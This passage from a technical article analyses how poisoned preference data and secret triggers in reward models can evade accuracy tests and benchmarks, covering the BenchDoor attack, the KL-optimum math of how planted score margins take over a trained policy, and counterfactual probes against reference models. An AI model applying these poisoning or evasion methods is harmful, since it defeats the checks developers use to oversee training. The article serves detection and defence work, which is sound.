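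Nearly all of those 3.9 million pairs are needed to average out the two models' disagreement on ordinary pairs. If the models agreed on every ordinary pair and differed on every target pair, the formula would give fewer than 40,000.

A test set made only of target pairs can be far smaller, because accuracy on it falls by the full 45 points, from about 73% to 28%. The formula then gives 16 pairs per model, though its normal approximation is rough for so few pairs and an exact test would need around 20. If 0.1% of a dataset's pairs contain the target, a tester would find 16 of them by searching about 16,000 pairs, and those 16 would show the drop as clearly as a mixed test set of 15 million. But the tester has to know what to search for, and anyone who tries many candidate targets must also allow for false alarms.

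### Rare targets and absent ones

If the target never occurs in the test set, as with a secret trigger, $f$ is zero and the formula gives no finite test size. Scoring more ordinary prompts won't reveal the poisoning.

If 0.1% of pairs mention a brand name, a test set of 2,200 pairs contains about two such pairs on average, though one such set in nine contains none. Drawing more pairs, or searching a larger dataset for the name, will eventually turn up enough of them.

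The tester can't always tell whether a word is absent or just rare. Finding no mention of it in 2,200 pairs shows, with 95% confidence, only that it appears in less than about 0.14% of pairs from the same source. Someone has to write a truly absent trigger into the prompts. Writing new pairs for a rare target is optional, but it is usually quicker than waiting for them to appear.

### Differences between training runs

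A very large test can show that two particular models differ in accuracy, but poisoning is only one possible reason. Models can also differ because of their random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that models differing only in their seed reach nearly equal accuracy but disagree on individual predictions.

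Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward-model accuracy varies with the random seed. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness data, the standard deviation of accuracy among the 25 untampered models was between 0.3 and 0.8 points. If a developer's new reward model scores half a point below the last one, the seed alone could explain the drop.

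Separating poisoning from this variation takes repeated training runs, and more test pairs can't replace them. If single runs vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average accuracies of two groups of $k$ runs differ with standard error $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/k}$. The same reasoning as before gives

$$k = \frac{2 \times 7.85\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

*What Broke & Why* (2026) does this calculation for reinforcement learning on language models, where $\sigma$ was about 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain needs 16 runs per configuration, and detecting a 2-point gain needs about 99. Reward models vary less. With $\sigma = 0.5$ points, detecting corruption in a target that makes up 1% of the test would take about 20 reward models trained on the suspect data and 20 trained on trusted data. At 0.1%, it would take roughly 1,900 of each.

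Those figures may be too high, because part of the measured spread probably comes from the validation sets. Two equally accurate models that differ on 10% of 2,300 pairs will typically score 0.7 points apart just because of which pairs are in the set. With unlimited test pairs, the spread between seeds could be smaller, but even at 0.1 points, detecting a 0.1% target would take 78 runs on each side. The spread can also come from training itself. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning of a language model with only the seed changed, and found that the training variance was about twice the variance from sampling questions.

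The same margin of error applies to the published attacks. Rando and Tramèr's largest fall in clean accuracy is 1.6 points, which is within the 95% interval of about ±2.5 points for the difference between two scores on separate samples of 2,200 pairs. "Unchanged" clean accuracy in those studies therefore means unchanged to within a point or two. The attacks could have caused a small real loss, but a developer with a test set of the same size would not detect it either.

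### Noise in the test labels

Errors in the test labels make a fall in accuracy look smaller. If each label is wrong with the same probability $e$ for every pair, a model with true accuracy $A$ scores $A(1-e) + (1-A)e$. The measured fall is therefore the true fall multiplied by $1-2e$. For annotators who agree with the majority 84% of the time, $e$ is 0.16 and the factor is 0.68.

The 45-point fall was measured with labels of that kind, so it would correspond to about 66 points on a test with verified answers. The untampered model would also score 85% on that test instead of 74%, which reduces the variance. Together, these changes reduce the number of pairs needed per model for a 0.1% target from 15 million to about 4.5 million.

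In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the sources of annotator disagreement into ten categories and found that most of it came from factors such as underspecified requests and differences in taste about response style, not from random error. Label noise therefore concentrates on certain kinds of prompt, which matters most if the attacker's target is one of them. The largest possible fall in accuracy, from $A_t$ to $1 - A_t$, is $2A_t - 1$. On a contested subject where even an untampered model agrees with the labels only 60% of the time, a complete reversal lowers accuracy by 20 points, and a test made only of such pairs would need 95 per model instead of 16. Political topics, which were among the targets Baumgärtner and colleagues chose, could well fall into this group.

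### When the test carries the attacker's labels

All the calculations above assume that the attacker did not influence the test labels. A developer who sets aside a random tenth of a purchased dataset for testing can't be sure of this. If 5% of the dataset is poisoned, so is about 5% of the held-out part. The attacker chose the "correct" answers for those pairs, so a reward model that has learned the poison is scored as right on them. Overall accuracy still changes by $f$ times $D$, but it rises instead of falling.

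The untampered 7B model ranked 73.3% of the triggered pairs correctly by the honest labels, so it would agree with flipped labels on 26.7%. The 7B model trained with 5% poison would agree with them on 71.8%. Suppose that both models score 74% on honest pairs and that 5% of the test set is poisoned. The untampered model then scores 71.6% overall and the poisoned model 73.9%. A developer who deleted the bad pairs from the training data but left them in the test set would see accuracy drop by 2.3 points after retraining, and might conclude that the cleaning had made the model worse.

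Baumgärtner and colleagues scored their reward models separately on held-out pairs with the attacker's labels. On Anthropic's data, where both models averaged 71.8% on clean pairs, the results for the three kinds of poisoned pair were:

| What the attacker's label prefers | Untampered model agrees | Poisoned models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Planted reply over the reply people rejected | 57.7% | 91.4% |
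| Planted reply over a mention in the opposite tone | 49.7% | 91.9% |
| Rejected reply over a mention in the opposite tone | 42.3% | 61.1% |

The clean test did not include these pairs, but the effect of adding them is easy to estimate. Poisoned pairs made up 4.3% of the combined training data, and half of them were the kind in the top row. On a random held-out sample with the same mixture, the untampered model would score about 70.9% and the poisoned one about 72.3%.

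Dividing the data by annotator instead of by pair prevents some of this. If nobody who labelled a test pair also labelled a training pair, a lone dishonest annotator can't influence both. *What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020) recommended such splits for questions about videos, after finding that models learned to guess the answers to particular annotators' questions. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), accuracy on a set of science questions was 12 to 23 points lower in splits by annotator than in random splits of the same size, so a developer who switches methods should expect a lower score even without poisoning. The split doesn't protect against an attacker who runs several accounts or operates the labelling platform. And a test set with only honest annotators' pairs won't contain a secret trigger, so the false gain disappears but the poison remains undetected.

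Inspecting the test set by hand is another option, but it is unreliable. According to *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), most defences against poisoning assume a clean base set. People asked to pick clean examples out of a poisoned image dataset missed many of the poisoned ones. New labels from trusted people are safer, and a developer who suspects a particular target needs only a few dozen pairs.

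### Poisoned data that raises a benchmark score

BenchDoor, an attack published in October 2026, relies on the habit of judging training data by benchmark gains. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues wanted data that would implant a hidden behaviour and also improve the score, so that developers would have a reason to adopt it. They studied fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B on multiple-choice exam questions, tweet sentiment classification, and answering harmless requests on sensitive topics without refusing. These are language models, not reward models, so the results show how benchmark gains can mislead but provide little evidence of how strongly a reward model would react.

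The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations of model, task and scenario. At poison rates of 2% to 10%, the models also showed the attacker's behaviour on 82% to 100% of held-out inputs that contained the trigger.

In the scenario closest to an ordinary clean test, Wu, Hong and colleagues poisoned only the training data and left the benchmark untouched. Scores rose by 2.3 to 37.3 points, and the attack succeeded on at least 91.7% of triggered inputs. The clean examples in the data probably account for the gain, since the baseline model had not trained on that task's data. When the researchers raised the poison rate, the gain shrank on every task. A developer who compares scores before and after adding a dataset sees the gain from its clean examples minus the loss from the poisoned ones. To measure that loss, the developer would need the same dataset without the poison, which they don't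 have.

In three other scenarios, the attacker poisons the benchmark's test set, and the developer trains on the test items or on paraphrases of them. Direct reuse raised Qwen's score on the exam questions from 58.7% to 99.0%. Most of that gain is memorization, so it is a poor guide to results on an honestly held-out test. The poisoned labels also contributed. On the exam and sentiment tasks, gains generally rose as a higher poison rate strengthened the attack, because the attacker's answers counted as correct. On the refusal task, the two goals conflicted because the benchmark rewards helpful answers while the attack induces refusals. Poisoning likewise raises a reward model's score, instead of lowering it, when the test carries the attacker's labels.

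In the remaining scenario, the attacker controls both the training data and the test. The wording of the instructions hints at the right answer in the exam and sentiment tasks, and the model learns to exploit the hint. The test contains no poisoned examples, so searching it for poisoned pairs would find nothing.

The study ran each configuration only once, so it doesn't show how much the gains vary between seeds. It also didn't test whether developers would adopt the data.

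A smaller experiment by Wu, Hong and colleagues is closer to reward modelling. They used DPO to train two models on Anthropic's preference pairs, 10% of them poisoned to favour responses that criticize AI. Scores on a helpfulness benchmark rose by 1 point for Pythia-2.8B and 18.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B. The share of poisoned training pairs on which the model gave the attacker's response a higher probability than the alternative rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen. But only 30% of Pythia's answers to new prompts about AI were negative, and only 7% of Qwen's. The models had learned the attacker's ranking almost completely, but neither the benchmark nor most of their answers showed it.

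## What pairwise ranking leaves out

Clean accuracy could miss poisoning even with unlimited, honestly labeled test pairs. Such a test would have no sampling error, so reversed rankings on any topic it covered would measurably lower accuracy, however rare the topic. But accuracy measures only which response the reward model scores higher, not by how much, while training depends on the size of the reward. The test responses also differ from those a policy writes after training.

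### From scores to probabilities

In the usual form of RLHF, training rewards the policy for high scores and penalizes it for drifting away from the language model it started as. Researchers call that starting model the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. (It has nothing to do with the reference model, the trusted reward model that a tester uses for comparison.) The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ maximizes

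$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The probabilities must sum to 1, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y \mid x)$ equals the same constant. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

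where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, build their analysis of reward models on this formula.

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response 0.1% of the time, and all other responses share one score. If the rare response scores 5 points higher and $\beta = 1$, its weight grows by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$, from 0.001 to 0.148. The others keep a combined weight of 0.999, so the rare response's new probability is $0.148/1.147$, or about 13%. With an advantage of 8 points, the factor is 2,981 and the probability is about 75%.

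| Score advantage ($\beta = 1$) | Probability before training | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 13% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 75% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 96% |

Clean accuracy counts every row as one win. The margin in the second row fits annotators who prefer a response three times out of four, and it barely changes what the policy writes.

Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, so the same margin can be harmless in one training run and dominant in another. Lamparth and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02 in their experiment, where a margin of 0.1 would have the same effect as 5 points at $\beta = 1$. Actual training may stop far short of the optimum (theirs ran for 600 steps), so the formula gives the direction and limit of the pressure, not a forecast of the result. Some developers also periodically reset the penalty's reference to the latest policy.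 *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ such rounds have the same optimum as a single round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. Two rounds would raise the probability of the response with a 5-point advantage to 96%.

### Identical rankings, different policies

If a reward model's scores all double, every ranking stays the same, but the policy behaves as if $\beta$ had halved. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure that depends only on the order of the scores, including accuracy and win rates, can detect this change.

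An attacker could therefore do damage without reversing any ranking. Suppose that 55% of annotators prefer the version of an answer that mentions a certain brand. The margin that matches their preferences is about 0.2, and training with it raises the probability of such a response from 0.1% to 0.12%. If poisoned labels push the margin to 5, the probability rises to 13%. The reward model still ranks the majority's choice higher, so targeted accuracy would not change either. The published attacks that report both clean and targeted accuracy all changed rankings, so nobody seems to have measured this case. A tester could look for it by comparing the size of the model's margins with the size of a trusted model's.

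Best-of-N sampling is less exposed to inflated scores because it uses only their order. If a response with a 0.1% chance of being sampled outranks all others, a system that draws 16 responses will return it about 1.6% of the time, whether its score is higher by 0.01 or by 8.

Experiments with ordinary reward models also suggest that accuracy only loosely predicts what training produces. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy, and reward models of similar accuracy led to different policies. In Malik and colleagues' study, eight strong reward models scored from 55.5 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2. The policies trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on downstream tests, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. All eight share a lineage with the policy, so the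 comparison covers a narrow range.

One explanation, from *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some do no harm to training and a few even help. Weighting errors by their harm usually made accuracy a better predictor of the trained model's performance, though sometimes still a weak one.

By contrast, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared several measures and found that accuracy on human preferences best predicted how people later rated the trained model on a crowdsourced platform. The two findings are compatible, since a generally better reward model will tend to be both more accurate and more useful. But that tendency offers little assurance about a reward model that an adversary has tampered with, because the adversary chooses where the errors fall. The same study observed that the policy can exploit a weakness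 in any domain, and that a pessimistic lower bound on a reward model's score may predict the outcome better than its average score.

### Where the test responses come from

Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two distributions of prompts and responses. The audit distribution, $\mu_{\text{aud}}$, is the one on which a tester measures the reward model, such as the pairs in a benchmark. The policy-induced distribution is what results when prompts come from a fixed source $\mathcal{D}$ and the policy answers them:

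$$\mu_\pi(x,y) = \mathcal{D}(x)\,\pi(y \mid x).$$

If the tester drew 1,000 responses from the reference policy, about one would be the 0.1% response from the example above. After training with an 8-point advantage for that response, it would make up about 750 of 1,000.

According to Lamparth and colleagues, Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that low expected error on the test data does not in general guarantee low regret, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the best one available. Even with a KL penalty, regret can be high despite low error when the trained policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

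By the formula for the optimum, a response with probability $q$ under the reference policy takes up half of the trained policy's output when its score exceeds the others by $\beta \ln\frac{1-q}{q}$. At $\beta = 1$, that gap is 6.9 points for a 0.1% response and 13.8 points for a one-in-a-million response. If the whole gap is reward-model error, the average error on the reference policy's responses is 0.0069 in the first case and 0.000014 in the second. However small a positive limit we set on the average error, a rare enough response can stay within it and still take up half of the output.

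### How much a guarantee can limit

The rarer a response is, the larger the scoring error must be to make it common. If a developer clips the scores so that no two differ by more than 10 points, then at $\beta = 1$ the probability of a one-in-a-million response can rise to at most 2.2%. A larger $\beta$ lowers that limit but also reduces the improvement from accurate rewards.

A bound on the largest error is much more useful than a bound on the average error. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) bounds the gap between the optimal policies for two reward functions by an exponential in the difference between the reward functions divided by $\beta$. If the learned score is never more than 0.1 points from the true one and $\beta = 1$, the average ratio between the two policies' probabilities is at most $e^{0.2}$, or 1.22. With errors of up to 8 points, the bound is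 $e^{16}$, nearly 9 million. A finite test set can't establish the largest error, though, because the tester would have to score every response the policy might write.

Another kind of bound combines the average error with a measure of how far the policy has moved. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses a coverage coefficient,

$$C = \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{train}})},$$

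where $\mu_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution of the reward model's training data. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ grows quickly when the policy often writes what that data rarely contained. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the policy's average reward error is at most $C$ times the root-mean-square error on the training data.

In the 8-point example, suppose the training responses came from the reference policy and the whole advantage is a mistake. The root-mean-square error of 0.25 looks small, but $C$ is about 24, so the bound is 6.0 points. The bound is tight because the actual average error under the trained policy is also 6.0. The developer could have used the bound to detect the problem only by tracking $C$ as well as the error.

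*Correlated Proxies* (2024) turns this idea into a training method. It penalizes the chi-squared divergence and proves that optimizing the penalized objective improves the unknown true reward. In the paper's reward-hacking environments, the method achieved higher true reward than the usual penalty on action probabilities. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the guarantee assumes that the learned reward has correlation $r$ with the true reward on the reference policy's responses, and uses a penalty of strength $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the learned reward.

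Poisoning makes that correlation hard to estimate. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 1, and poisoning adds 8 points to a random 0.1% of responses and changes nothing else. The correlation is 0.97, and the correct penalty strength is 0.25. But a random sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no poisoned ones. From such a sample, the developer would measure a perfect correlation and set the penalty to zero.

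*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a more optimistic result about the KL penalty. If the reward error is light-tailed, so that very large errors are extremely rare, weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. Heavy-tailed errors allow policies whose reward grows without limit while their quality stays at the base model's level. The reward models measured in the paper looked light-tailed. This is reassuring about accidental errors, but the guarantee applies as the penalty weakens, not at a fixed penalty. A planted error of a fixed 8 points is also light-tailed, and in the example it still takes up more than three quarters of the output at $\beta = 1$.

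### A proof about bias fixes

Lamparth and colleagues studied what happens when a developer corrects a known bias in a reward model. For example, reward models often favour long answers, so a developer might estimate how much each extra word adds to the score and subtract that amount. The developer then checks the corrected model on test data.

They classify the result by its effect on the trained policy. A successful fix raises the policy's true reward without shifting other unwanted attributes. In a contaminated success, true reward rises but another unwanted attribute, such as overconfidence, also shifts. In bias substitution, another unwanted attribute shifts and true reward does not rise. In overcorrection, true reward falls and no other unwanted attribute shifts.

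They prove that no score computed only on the audit distribution can tell these four outcomes apart, even if the tester knows the true reward of every test response. This covers accuracy, correlations between score and length, and any combination of such measures. Lamparth and colleagues include the headline accuracies of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench among these scores.

The proof uses a toy world in which three numbers describe a response. They can stand for length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone. The faulty reward model adds all three numbers, and the fix removes length from the sum. In the audit distribution, the three numbers are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

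The reference policy also produces normally distributed responses, but their length may correlate with confidence or quality. If the covariance matrix is $\Sigma$ and the reward weights length, confidence and quality by a vector $c$, the optimal policy is also normal, with the same covariance and mean $\Sigma c/\beta$. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average quality by minus the length-quality correlation, divided by $\beta$. If the reference policy's longer answers tend to be better, rewarding length also raised average quality, and the fix loses that gain.

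Lamparth and colleagues choose four reference policies and keep everything else the same. With $\beta = 1$, and 0.25 as the value of a correlation that they leave adjustable, the results are:

| Length-confidence correlation | Length-quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful fix |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
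| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reference policy plays no part in any test score, so every test score is the same in all four rows.

The proof requires the audit distribution to differ from the reference policy's output, as it does for standard benchmarks. If the test responses came from the reference policy, a tester who knew $\beta$ could weight each one by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and estimate what the trained policy would do. Lamparth and colleagues note that this estimate is unreliable when training concentrates on responses the reference policy rarely produces. In the 8-point example, 1,000 weighted responses give about as much information as two responses drawn from the trained policy.

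A companion theorem shows that a simple rule can assign the correct outcome if the tester has the responses of the policies trained before and after the fix, their true reward, and a list of the unwanted attributes to measure. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by changes in exactly those quantities. The theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what to measure, and on that basis Lamparth and colleagues advise testing a fix against at least two reference policies.

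The problem also appeared in real training, when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained against a Skywork reward model with a length penalty and four random seeds per setting. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy both stayed at the untrained model's level, so the penalty caused both changes. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of fix, but it shows that the failure also occurs outside the toy world.

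### How far the proof applies to poisoning

The proof does not depend on why the reward changed. Reversing the change gives the case of an attacker who adds a preference for length to a sound reward model, as Wang and colleagues did by flipping labels. Depending on the reference policy, the added preference could raise or lower the quality of the trained policy, and the test scores would be the same in both cases. So the theorem applies to one question about poisoning, which is how much harm a known change in the reward will do.

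A tester who had both versions of the reward model could easily detect the change, and the theorem does not rule this out. Its four cases look alike in the test because they all contain the same change to the model. In the toy audit data, the correlation between score and length is 0.58 with the length term and 0 without it.

A simpler argument shows that the change itself can be hidden. Suppose that the poisoned model gives the same score as a clean one to every prompt and response in the audit distribution, and differs only on cases that the distribution never contains. Every statistic of the test scores is then identical for the two models, even if the tester knows the true reward and has unlimited data. The policies trained on the two models can still differ greatly. If the reference policy writes responses in the untested set 0.1% of the time and poisoning adds 8 points to their scores,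 they make up 75% of the output at the optimum. Unlike the theorem's proof, this argument works with a single fixed reference policy.

Poisoning that affects only its target is a worst case. Real poisoning can spill over to similar content, as it may have done from Coca Cola to Pepsi in Baumgärtner and colleagues' models, and this spillover could show up in a test that never mentions the target. If the test does contain the target, the argument no longer applies. Unlimited honestly labeled pairs would then reveal reversed rankings, but not an inflated margin that leaves the ranking unchanged.

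The theorem about sufficient evidence only partly applies here. It assumes that the tester can judge the true quality of the trained policies' responses and has a trustworthy reward model for the "before" case, which a developer who bought the dataset may not have. It also assumes a list of attributes to measure. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that a clean result rules out a shift only in the listed attributes, and an attacker can choose an unlisted one.

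A secret trigger can also go unnoticed after policy training. Training changes the policy $\pi$ but not the prompt distribution $\mathcal{D}$, so only the responses change in the policy-induced distribution $\mu_\pi(x,y) = \mathcal{D}(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$. If no prompt in $\mathcal{D}$ contains the trigger, $\mu_\pi$ doesn't contain it either. A developer could train a policy against the poisoned reward model, read thousands of its answers and find nothing wrong until someone puts the trigger in a prompt.

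## Comparing responses that differ in one attribute

A tester who suspects a particular target can write it into responses or prompts and measure how the scores change, without waiting for it to appear in a test set. The usual tool is the counterfactual pair, which is two responses or two prompts that differ in only one attribute. If the attribute is praise for Coca Cola, one response might answer a question about party planning, and the other would give the same answer plus a friendly mention of the drink.

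Rando and Tramèr measured their attack in much this way, as did Baumgärtner and colleagues. Their results show that testers can find poisoning with this method when they ask about the right target and have an untampered model for comparison.

### Scoring edited responses

A probe of a response attribute takes five steps:

1. State the attribute narrowly enough that an editor can add it and leave the rest alone. "Recommends Coca Cola in one sentence" works better than "sounds commercial".
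2. Collect prompts where the attribute could plausibly come up. Fifty is a reasonable start.
3. For each prompt $x_i$, take a response $y_i$ without the attribute and write an edited version $y_i^{+}$ that has it.
4. Score both versions with the suspect model and record the change, $d_i = r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i)$.
5. Average the changes over all prompts.

Because the average uses the size of each change, the probe can also pick up an inflated margin that leaves every ranking correct.

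A simple program can edit some attributes. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, use fixed rules to swap demographic words and matching pronouns, for example changing "the female patient" to "the male patient", and leave every other word unchanged. Such rules can also replace one brand name with another. But adding a natural-sounding recommendation takes a person or a language model, and either may change more than the tester asked for.

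### Editing the prompt to look for a trigger

To test a suspected trigger, the tester edits the prompt and keeps the responses fixed. Comparing one response's score under the two prompts would be misleading. As Demir and colleagues point out, Bradley-Terry training compares only responses to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts need not be on a common scale. A new word in the prompt may raise every response's score by the same amount, which would not change how a policy trained on those scores behaves.

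One study found that a Skywork reward model gave the same response a higher score under prompts with white or male identities than under otherwise identical prompts. This need not affect training if the score rises equally for every response to a prompt, because the margins between responses stay the same. But the gap was larger for responses that the policy had written under those prompts. This extra gap changes the margins, so it can teach a policy to answer the two groups differently.

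The tester should therefore take two responses per prompt, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and measure how the trigger changes the margin between them. If $x_i'$ is the prompt with the suspected trigger added, the change is

$$t_i = \big[r(x_i',a_i) - r(x_i',b_i)\big] - \big[r(x_i,a_i) - r(x_i,b_i)\big].$$

Any constant added to the scores of both responses to the same prompt cancels. If a harmless response leads a harmful one by 1.2 points without the trigger word and trails it by 0.9 points with it, the change in the lead, $t_i$, is −2.1. The two responses need to differ in whatever the trigger is supposed to affect. Comparing two equally polite, equally harmless answers would reveal little even if the trigger reversed the model's judgement of harm.

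### Why the probe needs a reference model

An untampered reward model can favour the suspected attribute too. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained an untampered model on the Stanford data, and it scored the planted reply above the human-preferred one in 64.7% of pairs. A tester who took 50% as the neutral point and had 200 independent pairs would find this result about four standard errors above neutral and wrongly conclude that the model was poisoned.

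The opposite mistake is also easy to make. In Wang and colleagues' length attack, the longer response won 50.2% of pairs under the poisoned model and 41.5% under the untampered one, so comparing each rate with 50% makes the untampered model look biased and the poisoned one look unbiased.

So the tester runs the same pairs through a reference model and subtracts its result. The two models' scores may be in different units, since a training run can end with margins of 1 or of 10 points for similar preferences. Dividing each change by that model's typical margin puts them on one scale. For prompt $i$, the statistic is

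$$D_i = \frac{d_i^{S}}{s_S} - \frac{d_i^{R}}{s_R},$$

where $S$ is the suspect model, $R$ is the reference model, and $s_S$ and $s_R$ are the standard deviations of their margins on the same set of clean pairs. A few hundred clean pairs are enough, because a standard deviation estimated from 500 roughly normal values is accurate to about 3%. For a trigger, $t_i$ takes the place of $d_i$. The division does hide one thing. If an attacker had doubled all of the suspect model's scores, $D_i$ would not change, so the tester should also look at the raw margins.

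### An example with 50 prompts

Suppose the suspected attribute is a soft drink recommendation and the tester has written 50 pairs. On clean pairs, the margins have a standard deviation of 2.0 points for the suspect model and 1.5 points for the reference model. All numbers here are invented.

| Prompt | Suspect model's change | Divided by 2.0 | Reference model's change | Divided by 1.5 | $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
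| 1 | +2.40 | 1.20 | +0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | −0.40 | −0.20 | +0.30 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 3 | +1.80 | 0.90 | −0.15 | −0.10 | 1.00 |
| … | | | | | |
| Average of 50 | +1.30 | 0.65 | +0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Both models like the mention, but the suspect model likes it more, by 0.45 of a typical margin. If the 50 values of $D_i$ have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of their average is $0.9/\sqrt{50} = 0.127$, and

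$$t = \frac{0.45}{0.127} \approx 3.5.$$

With 49 degrees of freedom, a value this far from zero would occur by chance about once in a thousand tests. The 95% interval for the true average runs from 0.19 to 0.71. To check that a few extreme prompts aren't driving the result, the tester can count the positive values. If 36 of the 50 are positive, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time.

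A tester who tries many attributes needs a stricter significance threshold for each one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. The result above would still be significant in a search over 20 attributes, where the limit is 0.25%, but not in a search over 100, where it is 0.05%.

With this much variation, fifty prompts give 80% power to detect a true average of about 0.36. Poisoning as strong as Baumgärtner and colleagues achieved should produce a much larger one. If the margins between planted and preferred replies are normally distributed with the same spread before and after poisoning, the rise in win rate from 22.2% to 87.8% on Anthropic's data corresponds to a shift of 1.9 standard deviations, and the smaller rise on the Stanford data to a shift of 0.9. Detecting an average half as large as 0.36 would take 200 prompts.

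### Choosing the reference model

The best reference model is one the developer trained with the same base model and recipe but without the suspect data. To check whether a newly bought dataset is safe, the developer can use the reward model from before the purchase as the reference, since the new data is then the main systematic difference between the two models.

A downloaded reference model is a weaker choice. It may share public training data with the suspect model, as the Skywork and INF-ORM models do, having been trained on versions of one collection. If the shared data contains the poison, the mention shifts both models' scores and $D_i$ stays near zero. The reference model may also have its own biases, like the demographic ones in the Skywork model. A reference model that already rewards the attribute makes the suspect's shift look smaller, and one that penalizes it makes a clean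 model look poisoned.

The t-test in the example shows only that two particular models react differently to the mention. Two untampered models may also differ, because of their data or random seeds. A better test compares the suspect with the variation among several reference models. Suppose five untampered models react to the mention with average changes of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35 in standardized units. Their mean is 0.20, as before, and their standard deviation is 0.13. The suspect's 0.65 is still the highest, but a t-test that treats the five as a sample of untampered models gives a probability of about 3% instead of 0.1%. The 3% figure is probably fairer, because the developer wants to know whether the suspect differs from clean models in general.

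### What else the edit changes

An edit that adds a recommendation also makes the response longer, which may raise its score by itself. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tracks four surface features that can affect scores: the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. A tester can count these in both versions and discard pairs that differ too much. *BiasReducer* (2026) links each attribute it studies to a measurable signal in the text, and for most attributes it uses rewrites that strengthen or weaken the attribute. Counting won't catch changes in fluency or correctness, so the tester should also read a sample of the pairs.

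Baumgärtner and colleagues limited differences in length by having PaLM 2 generate eight rewrites per reply and discarding any more than 1.5 times as long as the original, but they couldn't remove PaLM 2's style. Their unpoisoned Stanford model scored the planted reply above the human one in 62.1% of pairs when it praised the entity and 67.4% when it criticized it, so something other than tone was raising the scores. When PaLM 2 wrote both replies and they differed in tone, the same model scored the praise higher in 46.5% of pairs, close to an even split. Models poisoned in favour of praise did so in 91.4%. Using PaLM 2 for both replies thus gave a baseline closer to neutral, and the effect of the poisoning was still clear.

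Even a careful edit changes the wording, and a model may react to any change of wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show this in *Compared to What?* with language models that answer medical questions. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 exam questions changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time, and paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1% of the time. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first alone does not show gender bias.

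Their remedy is a control edit, usually a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text as the edit being tested. The sizes must match because larger rewordings have larger effects. When they raised the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of cases in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed its advice on whether a patient could manage at home rose from 6% to 14%. They then repeated an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect beyond that of the matched paraphrase, and none of the five concerned gender.

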